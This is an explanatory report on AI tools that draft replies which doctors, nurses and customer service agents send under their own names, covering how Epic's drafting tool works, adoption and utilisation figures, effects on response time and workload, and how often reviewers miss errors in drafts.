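# AI systems that draft messages professionals send under their own names

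## What these systems are and how a draft becomes a message

AI drafting tools write messages for professionals to send under their own names. In the typical medical case, a patient writes to a doctor through a hospital's website and a language model drafts a reply. The doctor then edits and sends that reply or discards it and writes another. Nurses, therapists, coaches, customer service agents and teachers writing to parents can work the same way. The draft is the text the system writes, the professional is the person whose name the message carries, the recipient is the patient, client or customer who reads it, and review is the professional's reading and correction of the draft before the message is sent.

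Chatbots that answer people directly fall outside this practice because no professional stands between the software and the reader. Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, sells both chatbots and drafting tools. Epic says its chatbot, Emmie, helps patients schedule appointments and understand their bills. Its drafting tool, Art, drafts text for clinicians. Ambient documentation tools, which turn a recorded consultation into a note for the medical record, also fall outside the practice, though the boundary is less clear. Memorial Hermann (2026), a hospital system in Houston, uses Art to draft a plain-language explanation of test results while the clinician reviews them. Epic offers Art as a documentation assistant, but this explanation is a drafted message because it goes to the patient, even if the patient has not asked a question.

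### The recipient's position

The vendor sells the AI system and may build it on another company's language model, as Epic did with OpenAI's. The deploying organisation is the hospital, practice or company that gives the system to its staff.

The person affected by a language model's words is usually the person using it. Someone who gets a poor answer from a chatbot can ask again, point out the mistake or close the window. When the model drafts a message for a professional to send, only the professional can do these things. A patient who doubts a sentence can write back, but the question goes to the doctor, who may not remember which sentences came from the software, and it may prompt the software to draft another reply. Patients also cannot refuse a tool they do not know is being used, and hospitals differ on whether and how they tell recipients that AI helped.

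Communication researchers were calling this AI-mediated communication before hospitals had the tools for it. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines it as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". Many of the paper's examples are modest, such as spelling correction and the ready-made replies Gmail offers under an email. The paper classifies systems by how much of the message the AI changes, the medium, the goal, whether the AI acts for the sender or the receiver, and how much autonomy it has. A system that drafts replies to patients ranks high on the first scale and low on the last, because the software writes the whole text but nothing is sent until the professional acts. The definition requires the software to represent a person, but it doesn't require anyone to review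 the messages. It therefore excludes Siri and Alexa, which represent no other person, and includes a bot that talks to voters on a candidate's behalf, even if nobody checks its words.

A professional's message also represents an institution, unlike a private email. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) points out that a teacher writing to parents speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment the message conveys. The same holds for a nurse writing for a clinic.

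Managers have long signed letters drafted by secretaries, and law partners have signed letters drafted by junior lawyers. In medicine, a message to a particular doctor has never guaranteed an answer from that doctor. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, patients address messages to individual clinicians, but other clinicians and office staff may have access and reply, according to *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*. Slides from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) show this arrangement as a way to manage volume, with team members handling what falls within their training and forwarding the rest. A nurse who writes for a doctor can ask questions in person and explain the wording afterwards. With a drafting tool, the person who signs has to do the checking and explaining for text they did not write.

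### From the patient's message to the draft

Art is the best documented of these systems, and hospitals adopted it because of the volume of messages physicians receive. Messages from patients through portals, the secure websites and apps for contacting clinicians, rose 153 per cent between 2020 and 2025, while office visits rose 17 per cent, according to AJMC's *Patient Portal Messages Outpace Office Visits* (2026). At NYU Langone, a New York health system, it is not uncommon for a physician to get more than 150 inbox messages in a day.

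Detailed accounts of the tool come from four health systems that used it in 2023 and 2024: Stanford, UC San Diego, UW Health in Wisconsin and the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. All four follow much the same steps.

When a message arrives, the system first checks whether it qualifies for a draft. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* that Stanford's five-week pilot excluded messages that were not in English, had attachments or came from a proxy for the patient. Of the 12,844 messages that staff answered during the pilot, 75 per cent had a draft. Another 20 per cent had none because of the exclusions, and 5 per cent because of technical limits such as too little computing capacity.

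A language model then assigns the message to one of four categories: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. At Stanford, Epic used GPT-3.5 Turbo for this step, which is smaller than the model that writes the drafts, to save money and computing power.

The category determines the prompt, which is the text that the drafting model receives as its input. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe the prompt at UW Health as a template that Epic's software fills with the patient's name, age, allergies, medicines and most recent clinical note from the record. The patient's message is also included. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages* explains that Epic's standard templates differ by category, so a question about laboratory results brings in the recent results and a refill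 request brings in the list of active medicines. The prompt also contains instructions around the data. In Wisconsin, the best-scoring candidate prompts cast the model as a primary care provider, asked for a formal greeting and a positive tone, and ruled out references to other doctors. The model thus writes as if it were the doctor but receives only the parts of the record selected in advance, so a fact outside that selection cannot enter the draft unless the patient mentions it.

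A larger model, GPT-4 in these pilots, then writes the text. A draft is of little use if it arrives after the doctor has opened the message. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that drafts took a mean of 55 seconds on one day at UC San Diego. If four minutes passed without a draft, the physician saw only the patient's message.

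Finally, the clinician sees the message and the draft together, with one button that opens a reply containing the draft and another that opens a blank reply. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians in Groningen could not send a draft straight to the patient, and that the hospital made review mandatory. Software can make clinicians open a draft before sending it, but it cannot make them read it, and how many mistakes get through has to be measured.

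Professionals may know little about how the drafts they send are produced. In the same Dutch account, a team of medical and technical experts tried each version of the prompts on at least 20 old patient messages per category, went through three to six versions, and then froze the wording for all 14 specialties. The clinicians who signed the replies had no access to the prompts, and the hospital's agreement with Epic bars it from publishing them. In Wisconsin, Epic also set the model's temperature, which controls how much its output varies from one run to the next, and the health system could not change it.

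These pilots used older models, and drafts can now be considerably better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated answers to 51 messages without knowing which system had produced them. On a five-point scale, Epic's drafts averaged 2.95, while those from two systems that the institution managed itself, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The clinicians also expected the latter two systems' drafts to need less editing, but the study didn't measure editing time.

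### One draft and the reply that went out

Tai-Seale and colleagues print a 103-word draft next to the 59-word reply that a San Diego physician sent instead. The patient had written about a knee, an elbow and some test results, judging from the answers.

After a greeting, the draft begins with the sentence "I'm glad to hear that your knee pain has improved on its own," which the physician kept. The draft then proposes discussing the elbow symptoms, and possibly an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy, at the coming appointment. The physician kept "Regarding your elbow pain" and replaced the rest, explaining that x-rays would probably not show much unless the patient had suffered a fall or a similar injury, and that a proper examination should come before exposing the patient to them. The physician also removed the mention of physical therapy and three sentences of general information: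 that no results had come in, where in the portal they would appear, and that the patient could book another appointment for any further concerns.

The draft leans towards imaging and the reply leans against it, so a patient who received the unedited draft might have expected an x-ray at the appointment. As Tai-Seale and colleagues note, the draft gave clinical advice, which was outside its scope. Both versions also end with an automatic line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited the message, so the draft included that statement before anyone had reviewed it.

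Another pair from the same pilot shows how a draft written in the first person can commit a doctor to specific actions. The patient was taking a drug for weight loss and had asked about a stronger dose. The model's 160-word draft included the sentence "I can write a new prescription for that dosage", a recommendation to make an appointment to discuss the change, and a promise to check the records to see whether more laboratory tests were due. In the 173-word reply, the physician expressed concern about the strength of the dose, asked what the patient thought, and said that the records had already been checked. The physician left the model's good wishes for the Fourth of July and a trip to Thailand unchanged.

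In both pairs, the edits changed the medical content but kept the courtesies. That would be awkward if it were general, since patients may take the warm sentences as the most personal part of a message. But the researchers picked these examples, and the one from Groningen was different. Its draft gave two dry sentences about norovirus and a stool sample, and the clinician added the sympathy. The clinician also changed the advised wait from three weeks to four and explained what would follow from a high result.

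### How many drafts professionals use

In the early pilots, professionals did not use most of the drafts. Studies usually measure use by the utilisation rate, the share of replies that the professional starts from the draft, but they calculate it with different denominators.

| Study | Professionals | Rate | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 162 clinicians, Stanford | 20% | Each clinician's replies with a draft available, then averaged across clinicians |
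| Afshar and colleagues | 27 physicians, Wisconsin | 17.5% | All drafts the system generated |
| Afshar and colleagues | The same site after 17 nurses joined | 35.8% | All drafts the system generated |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 100 clinicians, Groningen | 58% | All replies sent |

The rate depends a good deal on the denominator. Stanford's 20 per cent is an average across clinicians, so one who answered five messages counts as much as one who answered five hundred. Pooling all the replies gives a rate of about 14 per cent. Dividing by all drafts counts every message that nobody meant to answer against the tool, and there can be many of these. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* found that the software at a New York health system produced drafts for every message, including the 80 per cent that got no response.

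Clinicians at Groningen opened the draft for 58 per cent of replies, but in more than half of those, the final text matched less than a tenth of the draft on a standard measure of word overlap. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspect that some clinicians opened the draft by accident. Clinicians kept more than a tenth of the draft in 227 of 919 replies, or about one in four, which is much closer to the American figures.

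How often staff start from the draft varies by role as well as by site. At Stanford, clinical pharmacists in primary care did so in 44 per cent of cases and nurses in the same division in 11 per cent, although there were only eight pharmacists and four nurses. Nurses in gastroenterology started from the draft in 29 per cent of cases.

Hardly anyone sent a draft unchanged. In Wisconsin, physicians sent 18 of 7,605 drafts exactly as the model had written them and another 184 nearly so. Together those make up 2.6 per cent of all drafts but about 15 per cent of the ones physicians used, which is the more relevant figure for a patient whose doctor started from the draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which covers research up to September 2025, reports that in live pilots generally, people used few of the drafts and edited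 nearly everything before sending it.

### Customer service agents, therapists and coaches

Customer service agents receive drafts during a live conversation. As the chat proceeds, the software shows one or more suggested answers, and the agent clicks on one, edits it or types something else. The customer is waiting and the agent may have several chats open, so review may last only a few seconds. But the company runs the whole channel, so it can store each suggestion with the message the agent sent and could later check how often the two differ.

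A therapist or coach can draft messages without a dedicated product by copying a client's message into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, asking for a reply, and pasting the result into an email. The therapist chooses the background facts and writes the instructions, which Epic's template does automatically. This gives the therapist more control than a doctor has over Art. But private details about the client may go to a company that has no contract with the employer, and the employer may have no record of the draft.

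Clinicians do use general chatbots on their own initiative. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a qualitative study from South Korea, psychiatrists described using AI to summarise records, compare medications and prepare educational materials for patients. One had used a paid ChatGPT account for questions about medication and the literature, and found it useful but serious errors "often noticeable". These tasks are related to writing replies to individual patients but distinct from it, so they can't be used to infer an adoption rate for AI-drafted replies.

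### Adoption

The most reliable figures come from American medicine. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country, and found that 42 per cent used AI to generate patient-portal messages. By comparison, 73 per cent used ambient documentation and 32 per cent had a chatbot for patients. Of the hospitals that generated portal messages with AI, 77 per cent relied solely on the company that supplied their health record system. Epic supplied that system to 53 per cent of all hospitals in the survey, so its decisions about templates and buttons affect many recipients.

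Individual doctors report less use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 19 per cent of physicians said they used AI to draft replies to portal messages, up from 9 per cent in 2024. The two surveys do not conflict, because a hospital can answer yes when only one department has the tool, and many of the physicians work in group or solo practices. Neither survey measured what share of messages began as AI drafts.

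Vendors' counts are harder to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic touts new AI applications to streamline charting* reported an early count of a million drafts a month from Art, across 150 health systems and medical groups. If clinicians there behaved like those in the pilots, they left most of those drafts unused. By March 2026 more than 85 per cent of Epic's customers used its AI in some form, according to HIT Consultant (2026), but that figure covers everything from billing to charting.

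None of these numbers carries over to customer service, therapy or coaching. Surveys of AI in customer service are useful here only if they separate drafts for human agents from bots that answer customers directly. No hospital or vendor log records when therapists and coaches paste messages into a chatbot, so a count would have to rely on what they are willing to admit.

### Sending without review

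Some of Epic's products already act without staff checking each output, or soon will. Emmie answers patients' billing questions itself. Penny, the company's billing tool, drafts letters appealing insurers' refusals to pay, and Epic's *Real Results Right Now* says Penny will eventually complete appeal submissions independently, within limits that each organisation sets. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, October 2026) reported that the company was also looking at agents for routine medical visits.

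For clinical replies under a doctor's name, the Groningen system blocked direct sending, and NYU Langone expects benefits only if a human reviews the drafts. One enthusiastic physician in the San Diego pilot, however, hoped for a time when "minimal supervision would be needed". It is unclear whether any vendor now lets clinical replies go out under a professional's name without review.

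## What drafts do to speed, workload and service quality

Hospitals buy drafting tools so that patients get answers sooner and clinicians spend less time writing them. After Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York introduced Epic's tool across the organisation in December 2024, overall turnaround time rose by 8.6 per cent, but it was 29.5 per cent shorter when clinicians started from a draft, according to Yesil's *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (2026). The data come from a study that *JAMA Network Open* published in October 2026, covering 983,154 first responses that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025.

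### How replies can get slower and faster at once

The 8.6 per cent covers every reply, including those that clinicians wrote themselves, while the 29.5 per cent covers only replies that used a draft. Suppose replies took an average of 100 minutes before the tool arrived. Clinicians then used drafts for a fifth of replies, about the rate at Stanford, and those replies took 29.5 per cent less time than the others. If drafted replies took about 81 minutes and the rest about 115, the overall average would be 108.6 minutes. The 100 minutes is invented, but the percentages would be the same for any starting figure.

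The reason the average rose is less clear. Clinicians may have lost time reading drafts they then rejected. But the study was retrospective, as Overton (2026) notes in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, and the tool was in use for only about the last six months of a period of more than two years. Other things may have changed in those months. Patients across the country were also sending more messages, according to Olsen's *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (2026), and longer queues slow replies.

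The 29.5 per cent figure has a different weakness: clinicians chose when to use a draft. They presumably used one when it looked right, which is most likely when the question is simple. This is an inference about Columbia, but such selection could produce the whole difference. For example, simple questions might take 85 minutes to answer and hard ones 120, with or without the tool. If clinicians used drafts for all the simple questions and none of the hard ones, drafted replies would be 29 per cent faster even though the tool saved no time. Comparing only messages of the same type would help, but two questions about test results can still differ greatly in difficulty.

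Turnaround time also includes the hours a message waits before anyone deals with it. A question that needs a call to a colleague waits longer and is probably less likely to get a reply based on a draft. A hospital could separate the tool's effect from the clinician's choice of when to use a draft by giving the tool to a random half of its clinicians and comparing all the replies from each half, whether or not they used drafts. Randomising by clinician would also capture how time spent on one message delays the next.

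After-hours work did not fall overall at Columbia, where the change of 0.61 percentage points was not statistically significant. This overall figure combined two opposite patterns. For questions about test results that arrived during the day, using a draft went with a fall of 3.67 percentage points in after-hours replies. For messages that patients sent outside working hours, it went with a rise of 4.52 points. Yesil's explanation is that drafts helped clinicians finish the daytime questions before leaving and made it easier to answer the late ones from home. If so, some patients got an answer in the evening instead of the next morning, but clinicians gave up free time to send it. The same selection problem applies here, since doctors who are already working at night may be more likely to use a draft. The results also varied with how the researchers defined working hours.

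### The cost of unused drafts

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* used activity logs to follow 75 professionals at NYU Langone from October 2023 to August 2024. They received more than 55,000 messages, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, and used 19.4 per cent of the drafts available to them. Changes to the prompts raised use from 12 to 20 per cent, mostly among physicians. Turnaround was 6.76 per cent shorter with a draft, although the professionals took slightly more steps in the inbox to reply.

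NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds a message. If that is about 7 per cent, the whole turnaround was about five minutes. Few patients hear back from a hospital that fast, so the study was probably timing the clinician's work on a message, not the patient's wait. Its result and Columbia's may therefore measure different things, despite the shared name.

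The twenty seconds saved are also few compared with the time it takes to review drafts that nobody used. Most of those drafts were for the 80 per cent of messages that got no reply. TechTarget quotes the researchers' estimate that reviewing a draft adds 135.42 per cent to the time spent reading the patient's message alone. A message that takes 20 seconds to read would take about 47 seconds with its draft.

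By a rough calculation, time spent reading unused drafts could easily cancel the time saved. Of every 100 messages, about 20 got a reply, and if professionals used drafts for 19.4 per cent of those replies, they used about four. At 20 seconds each, those four drafts saved 80 seconds. Spending one second on each of the 96 unused drafts would take longer than that. The researchers could not tell from the logs whether professionals read the drafts they didn't use, so the time lost might be close to nothing or several times the time saved.

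The researchers recommend producing drafts more selectively. The software would then have to predict which messages the clinician will answer, and a wrong prediction would leave a clinician without a draft that might have helped. Preferences also differ by role. Physicians in the study favoured shorter drafts, while clinical support staff favoured more empathetic ones, so a single style is likely to suit one group at the other's expense.

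### Where the time goes when clinicians do use a draft

In the Groningen study, Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues timed the stages of a reply separately. Clinicians saved no time overall, even though they opened the draft for more than half of their replies. They spent less time writing but took longer to start acting on a message after opening it, probably because they had two texts to read instead of one.

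Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians edited AI-generated messages and how long the edits took. Messages involving clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling were so frequent that they took the most time in total. The two problems probably need different remedies. A draft may get an appointment wrong only because the system lacks access to the calendar, which the vendor could supply. When a physician rewrites advice about whether an elbow needs an x-ray, as in the San Diego example, the draft lacks a medical judgement that more data may not provide.

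Researchers have begun to measure formally how much editing drafts need, but the point at which a draft needs too much editing to be useful is still guesswork. Burdick, a Dartmouth clinician who is helping to develop a messaging tool called PortalPal, reports that physicians estimate they save about 25 per cent of their time on shorter messages. Longer drafts contain more errors to correct. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Burdick guesses that drafts will help substantially only once physicians change less than 30 per cent of the text.

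A small pilot suggests that AI drafts may not save much time even when they need very little editing. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports about patients with chronic diseases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed an estimated 8.3 per cent of the content, well under Burdick's threshold. They did not report a significant time saving, because they remained responsible for the reports and had to check all of the text. Three physicians are too few to generalise from, and reports may need more checking than short replies. But if checking takes most of the time, most of the work will remain even with newer models, whose drafts clinicians rate much more highly than those in the early pilots.

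### Less effort without less time

The first live pilots, at Stanford and San Diego in 2023, had already found no time savings. At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues found no change from before the pilot in the time clinicians spent reading messages, writing replies and completing them. However, the clinicians' average score for task load, a measure of how demanding they found the work, fell from 61.31 to 47.26, and their score for work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62, according to Physician's Weekly.

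Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may tire people less than writing, even when it takes as long. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop in scores implies. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed the surveys both before and after the pilot, and those who liked the tool may have been more willing to complete the second one. The pilot lasted five weeks, so the scores may also reflect the tool's novelty or clinicians' pleasure at seeing the hospital do something about the inbox.

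*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* reports that the San Diego study covered 10,679 replies from 122 physicians, in groups of 25, 27 and 70. The two smaller groups received the tool, and the largest, the comparison group, did not. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that physicians with drafts spent longer reading, took about as long to reply and sent significantly longer replies. Physicians valued the drafts as a compassionate starting point.

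Longer replies written in the same time could improve service if they give patients explanations that the doctor would otherwise have had no time to type. But the extra words might equally be general information of the kind the physician in the knee and elbow example deleted, and a word count doesn't show which. Most other evidence on quality comes from outside live practice. Guo and colleagues found that evaluators often judged AI-written replies as good as clinicians' or better, with empathy a particular strength in several studies, but most of the 35 studies they reviewed used simulated messages or old ones with the names removed. Columbia's turnaround figures don't measure accuracy or safety, and a fast reply that leaves the question open may only lead to another message.

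Clinicians' estimates of time saved are a poor substitute for logs. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* examined healthcare professionals' use of generative AI for documentation, a task related to drafting messages. Users believed they saved about 26 minutes a day, but their documentation burden did not differ significantly from that of similar colleagues who did not use it. Both could be true if checking takes up some of the time saved, or if the burden comes mainly from something a drafting tool cannot change, such as how much documentation the employer requires.

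Wang and Wang (2026), in *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, reviewed 17 studies of generative AI in hospital administration, messaging and documentation, and found that perceived workload, logged time and adoption did not reliably improve together. They advise hospitals to choose a denominator before launch, such as all messages eligible for a draft, and to record separately ineligible messages, system downtime and the times staff chose not to use the tool. They also recommend surveying people who stopped using a tool, because a survey of only the remaining users will make it look better than it is. Only one of the 17 studies reported the cost of implementation. A hospital could accept a tool that makes the inbox less tiring without making it shorter, but it would need to know how much the tool costs, including training and review.

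### Customer service

The results from customer service are better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat at a company that sells business software. An assistant built on a version of GPT-3 suggested replies and links to technical documents, and the customer saw only what the agent sent. The assistant's developers had trained it on the company's past conversations, using information about which agents performed best, so that its suggestions would resemble theirs.

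The company gave agents access to the assistant at different times. The researchers compared how an agent's results changed after getting it with how results changed over the same months among agents who did not yet have it. This removes the effects of lasting differences between agents and of anything that affected everyone at once, such as a faulty software update that brought in many complaints. Because the company did not assign access at random for most of the rollout, the comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

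Access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average. This figure includes agents who ignored the suggestions, and agents followed only about 38 per cent of suggestions on average. The comparable Columbia figure is therefore the 8.6 per cent slowdown, which also covers everyone with the tool, rather than the 29.5 per cent saving on replies for which clinicians chose to use it.

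The effect varied widely with agents' skill and experience. Less skilled and less experienced agents became faster and better, resolving about 30 per cent more problems per hour. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. One possible reason is that they accepted suggestions worse than what they would have written themselves.

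New agents also seem to have learned from the suggestions. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. If the gain had come only from saved typing, it should have disappeared. The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, which each agent seldom saw but which came up often enough across the company for the model to learn from them.

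Customers became more polite to agents who had the assistant and asked less often to speak to a manager. They may have been responding to more courteous wording, quicker solutions or more fluent English, but the study cannot fully separate these causes. Fluency also improved, particularly among agents outside the United States. Agents had fewer unpleasant exchanges, and the drop in requests for a manager suggests that fewer first conversations failed. But the study covered one company with one kind of product, and the rollout took place mainly in 2020 and 2021, with a much weaker model than those now available.

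### Why a new agent may gain more than an experienced doctor

The medical and customer service studies used different tools, tasks and measures, so any explanation of the gap between their results is an inference. The most natural one is that the suggestions differed in content. The support assistant passed on the habits of the company's best agents to agents who had not yet learned them. Epic's drafts in the early pilots came from a general model given instructions and part of the patient's record, without anything like a library of the hospital's best replies. An experienced doctor already knows how to answer most patients, so such a draft mainly saves typing.

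Thousands of customers have the same software and run into the same faults, so a solution that worked last month will probably work again. A useful suggestion therefore spares a new agent a search through the manual. A patient's question, by contrast, may depend on an examination, an allergy or a conversation that nobody wrote down. The doctor has to look at the record and check even a good draft against all of this before signing it. A wrong answer can also do more harm than a failed attempt to fix a payroll program.

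Wang and Wang describe a clinical messaging pilot that fits this account. Staff used 38 per cent of drafts and responded 13 seconds faster on average. Support staff saved 23 seconds and clinicians 3. But support staff probably handle more of the routine messages, such as those about appointments and forms, so the difference may come from the messages rather than the people answering them. A better test would randomly assign access to drafts among newly qualified and experienced doctors answering the same kinds of messages. If the newly qualified doctors gained much more, that would support the expertise explanation, although they would also be the least able to tell when a draft was wrong.

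## How well professionals catch mistakes in drafts

Hospitals and regulators count on the person who signs a draft to catch its mistakes. According to BMJ (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve what an AI system produces. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality calls the clinician the "final filter" for AI output, including drafted messages, but warns that people do not always review such output well. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) call vigilance an unreliable safeguard.

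*For the record*, a survey of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A reviewer can check a dictated note against what the clinician said. But a drafted reply contains judgements that the person signing it may not have made yet, so they may have nothing to compare it with.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

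Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that result from it. In an error of commission, the professional follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a doctor approves a drafted dose that conflicts with the patient's record. In an error of omission, the professional fails to act because the software did not prompt them to, as when a doctor forgets to ask about chest pain because the draft doesn't mention it.

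Anchoring is the tendency for people's judgement to shift toward the first answer they see. It can affect even careful readers. If a draft tells a patient to wait three weeks, a doctor who would have said six may think it over, decide that three is too short and settle on four.

Reviewers also become less alert when mistakes are rare. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. A doctor reviewing drafts at nine in the evening may be in all three situations.

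The best measurements of how rarity affects the share of targets people miss come from visual search, such as looking for weapons in baggage scans. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In this line of research, making targets rarer can by itself raise the share missed from 10 per cent to 30 or 40 per cent. People remain about as able to tell a target from a harmless object, but they want more evidence before they report one. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention.

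Reading a message is a different task from searching an image, so the effect may differ in size. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published. The effect was stronger when people were told after every trial whether they had been right, but doctors seldom find out whether they were right about a message they have sent. The loss of vigilance could therefore be smaller in an inbox than in the laboratory.

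### Six oncologists and GPT-4

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of drafted messages. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2023, the researchers had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question about symptoms, and an oncologist edited the cases for realism. GPT-4 also drafted answers. Six radiation oncologists first replied to the questions as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they were clinically acceptable to send. Each physician handled 26 cases, which gave 156 ratings of the drafts.

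In 11 of the 156 ratings, the physician saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one a risk of death. Some of these ratings may refer to the same draft, because 56 of the cases had two raters. The ratings don't show how much of the risk remains after review. In most of the harmful drafts, GPT-4 had misjudged how urgent the situation was or failed to convey it, which can lead a patient to delay care even if the draft explains the symptom correctly. Gaps in medical knowledge were less often the problem.

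The physicians' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. Two other physicians sorted the contents of the replies into ten categories, such as self-care advice and instructions to come in. The edited replies did not differ significantly from the drafts, but they differed clearly from the physicians' own replies. The drafts offered more education, self-care advice and guidance on what to do if things got worse than the physicians' own replies did. They less often told the patient to come in, whether urgently or not, or said what the doctor would do next, and this is the part of a reply where misjudging urgency does the most harm.

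Chen, Guevara and colleagues read the change in content as a sign of automation bias and anchoring. But the instructions may explain some of it, because a physician who has to make a text acceptable will leave in a harmless paragraph they wouldn't have bothered to write. Some of the additions were probably improvements, since a patient is better off knowing which symptoms should prompt a call. The researchers judged the drafts generally acceptable, and in 120 of the 156 ratings the physicians said the drafts made them more efficient.

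### What agreement between doctors means

Agreement between physicians about the content of replies also rose, from a kappa of 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones. Cohen's kappa measures how often two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Working alone, the physicians agreed on content only slightly more than chance would produce. Suppose, for illustration, that two doctors deciding whether to tell a patient to come in would agree half the time by chance. A rise in kappa from 0.10 to 0.52 would then mean that they agreed in 76 per cent of cases instead of 55 per cent.

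More agreement could be good for patients, because their advice would depend less on which doctor opened the message, but kappa doesn't measure whether the doctors are right. A draft might tell a chemotherapy patient with a fever to rest and see how it goes, when the patient needs to be seen at once. Two doctors who both left that sentence in would agree perfectly, and agreement would fall if one of them corrected it, even though the correction would make that doctor's patient safer. Telling better consistency from shared error requires a separate judgement of what each reply should have said, preferably from doctors who haven't seen the draft.

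The rise in agreement may also be partly due to padding. If two doctors both keep the same paragraph of self-care advice from the draft, the content of their replies will agree more, even if neither has changed their mind about anything important.

### Drafts that are "not completely wrong"

In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) studied what doctors choose to correct in AI drafts. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, a second edited GPT-4o's draft directly, and a third typed instructions telling the model what to change.

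| Method | Drafts changed | Average time per answer | Average time when the doctor changed the draft | Answers that drew a harmful rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing from scratch | No draft | 52 seconds | No draft | 14 of 144 |
| Editing directly | 34 of 144 | 28 seconds | 50 seconds | 7 of 144 |
| Giving instructions | 51 of 144 | 46 seconds | 85 seconds | 5 of 144 |

Doctors left most drafts unchanged, whereas in the live pilots they edited nearly every draft they used. The questions here were general and came without patient records, so many drafts may have needed no changes. Direct editing saved time only on the unchanged drafts, because changing a draft took about as long as writing an answer. The averages imply that doctors spent about 21 seconds on each unchanged draft, which is enough time to read a question and about 60 words of answer once, but not to look much up.

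In group discussions afterwards, doctors said they often let advice stand if it was "not completely wrong", even when it differed from their own practice. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but noticed that the draft said one week, decided the difference didn't matter, and left it. The patient then gets advice under the surgeon's name that the surgeon would not have given. Software that highlights doubtful passages would not help here, because the surgeon had already noticed the difference.

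The doctors did catch more obvious mistakes. GPT-4o answered no when asked whether surgeons put a needle in the eye during the operation. Of the two doctors who received that draft, one wrote that surgeons do use needles for some steps, and the other had the model delete the sentence. Another doctor spotted that the advice to fast for six hours suited general anaesthesia, while cataract patients usually have a local anaesthetic and need to fast for only two.

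Letting doctors give the model instructions created a new source of error. The model misapplied their instructions five times, for example by deleting the second sentence when a doctor had asked it to remove the third. The screen marked every change in colour, which helped the doctors notice these mistakes.

Other ophthalmologists from the group rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They rated the answers that began as drafts higher for accuracy, completeness and safety than the ones doctors wrote alone. The answers doctors wrote alone were very short, at about 90 characters, and doctors answering real patients might have taken more care. Still, a professional's unaided reply can also be wrong, so a drafting tool leaves patients worse off only if the errors professionals miss in its drafts outnumber or outweigh the ones it prevents.

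### What a draft leaves out

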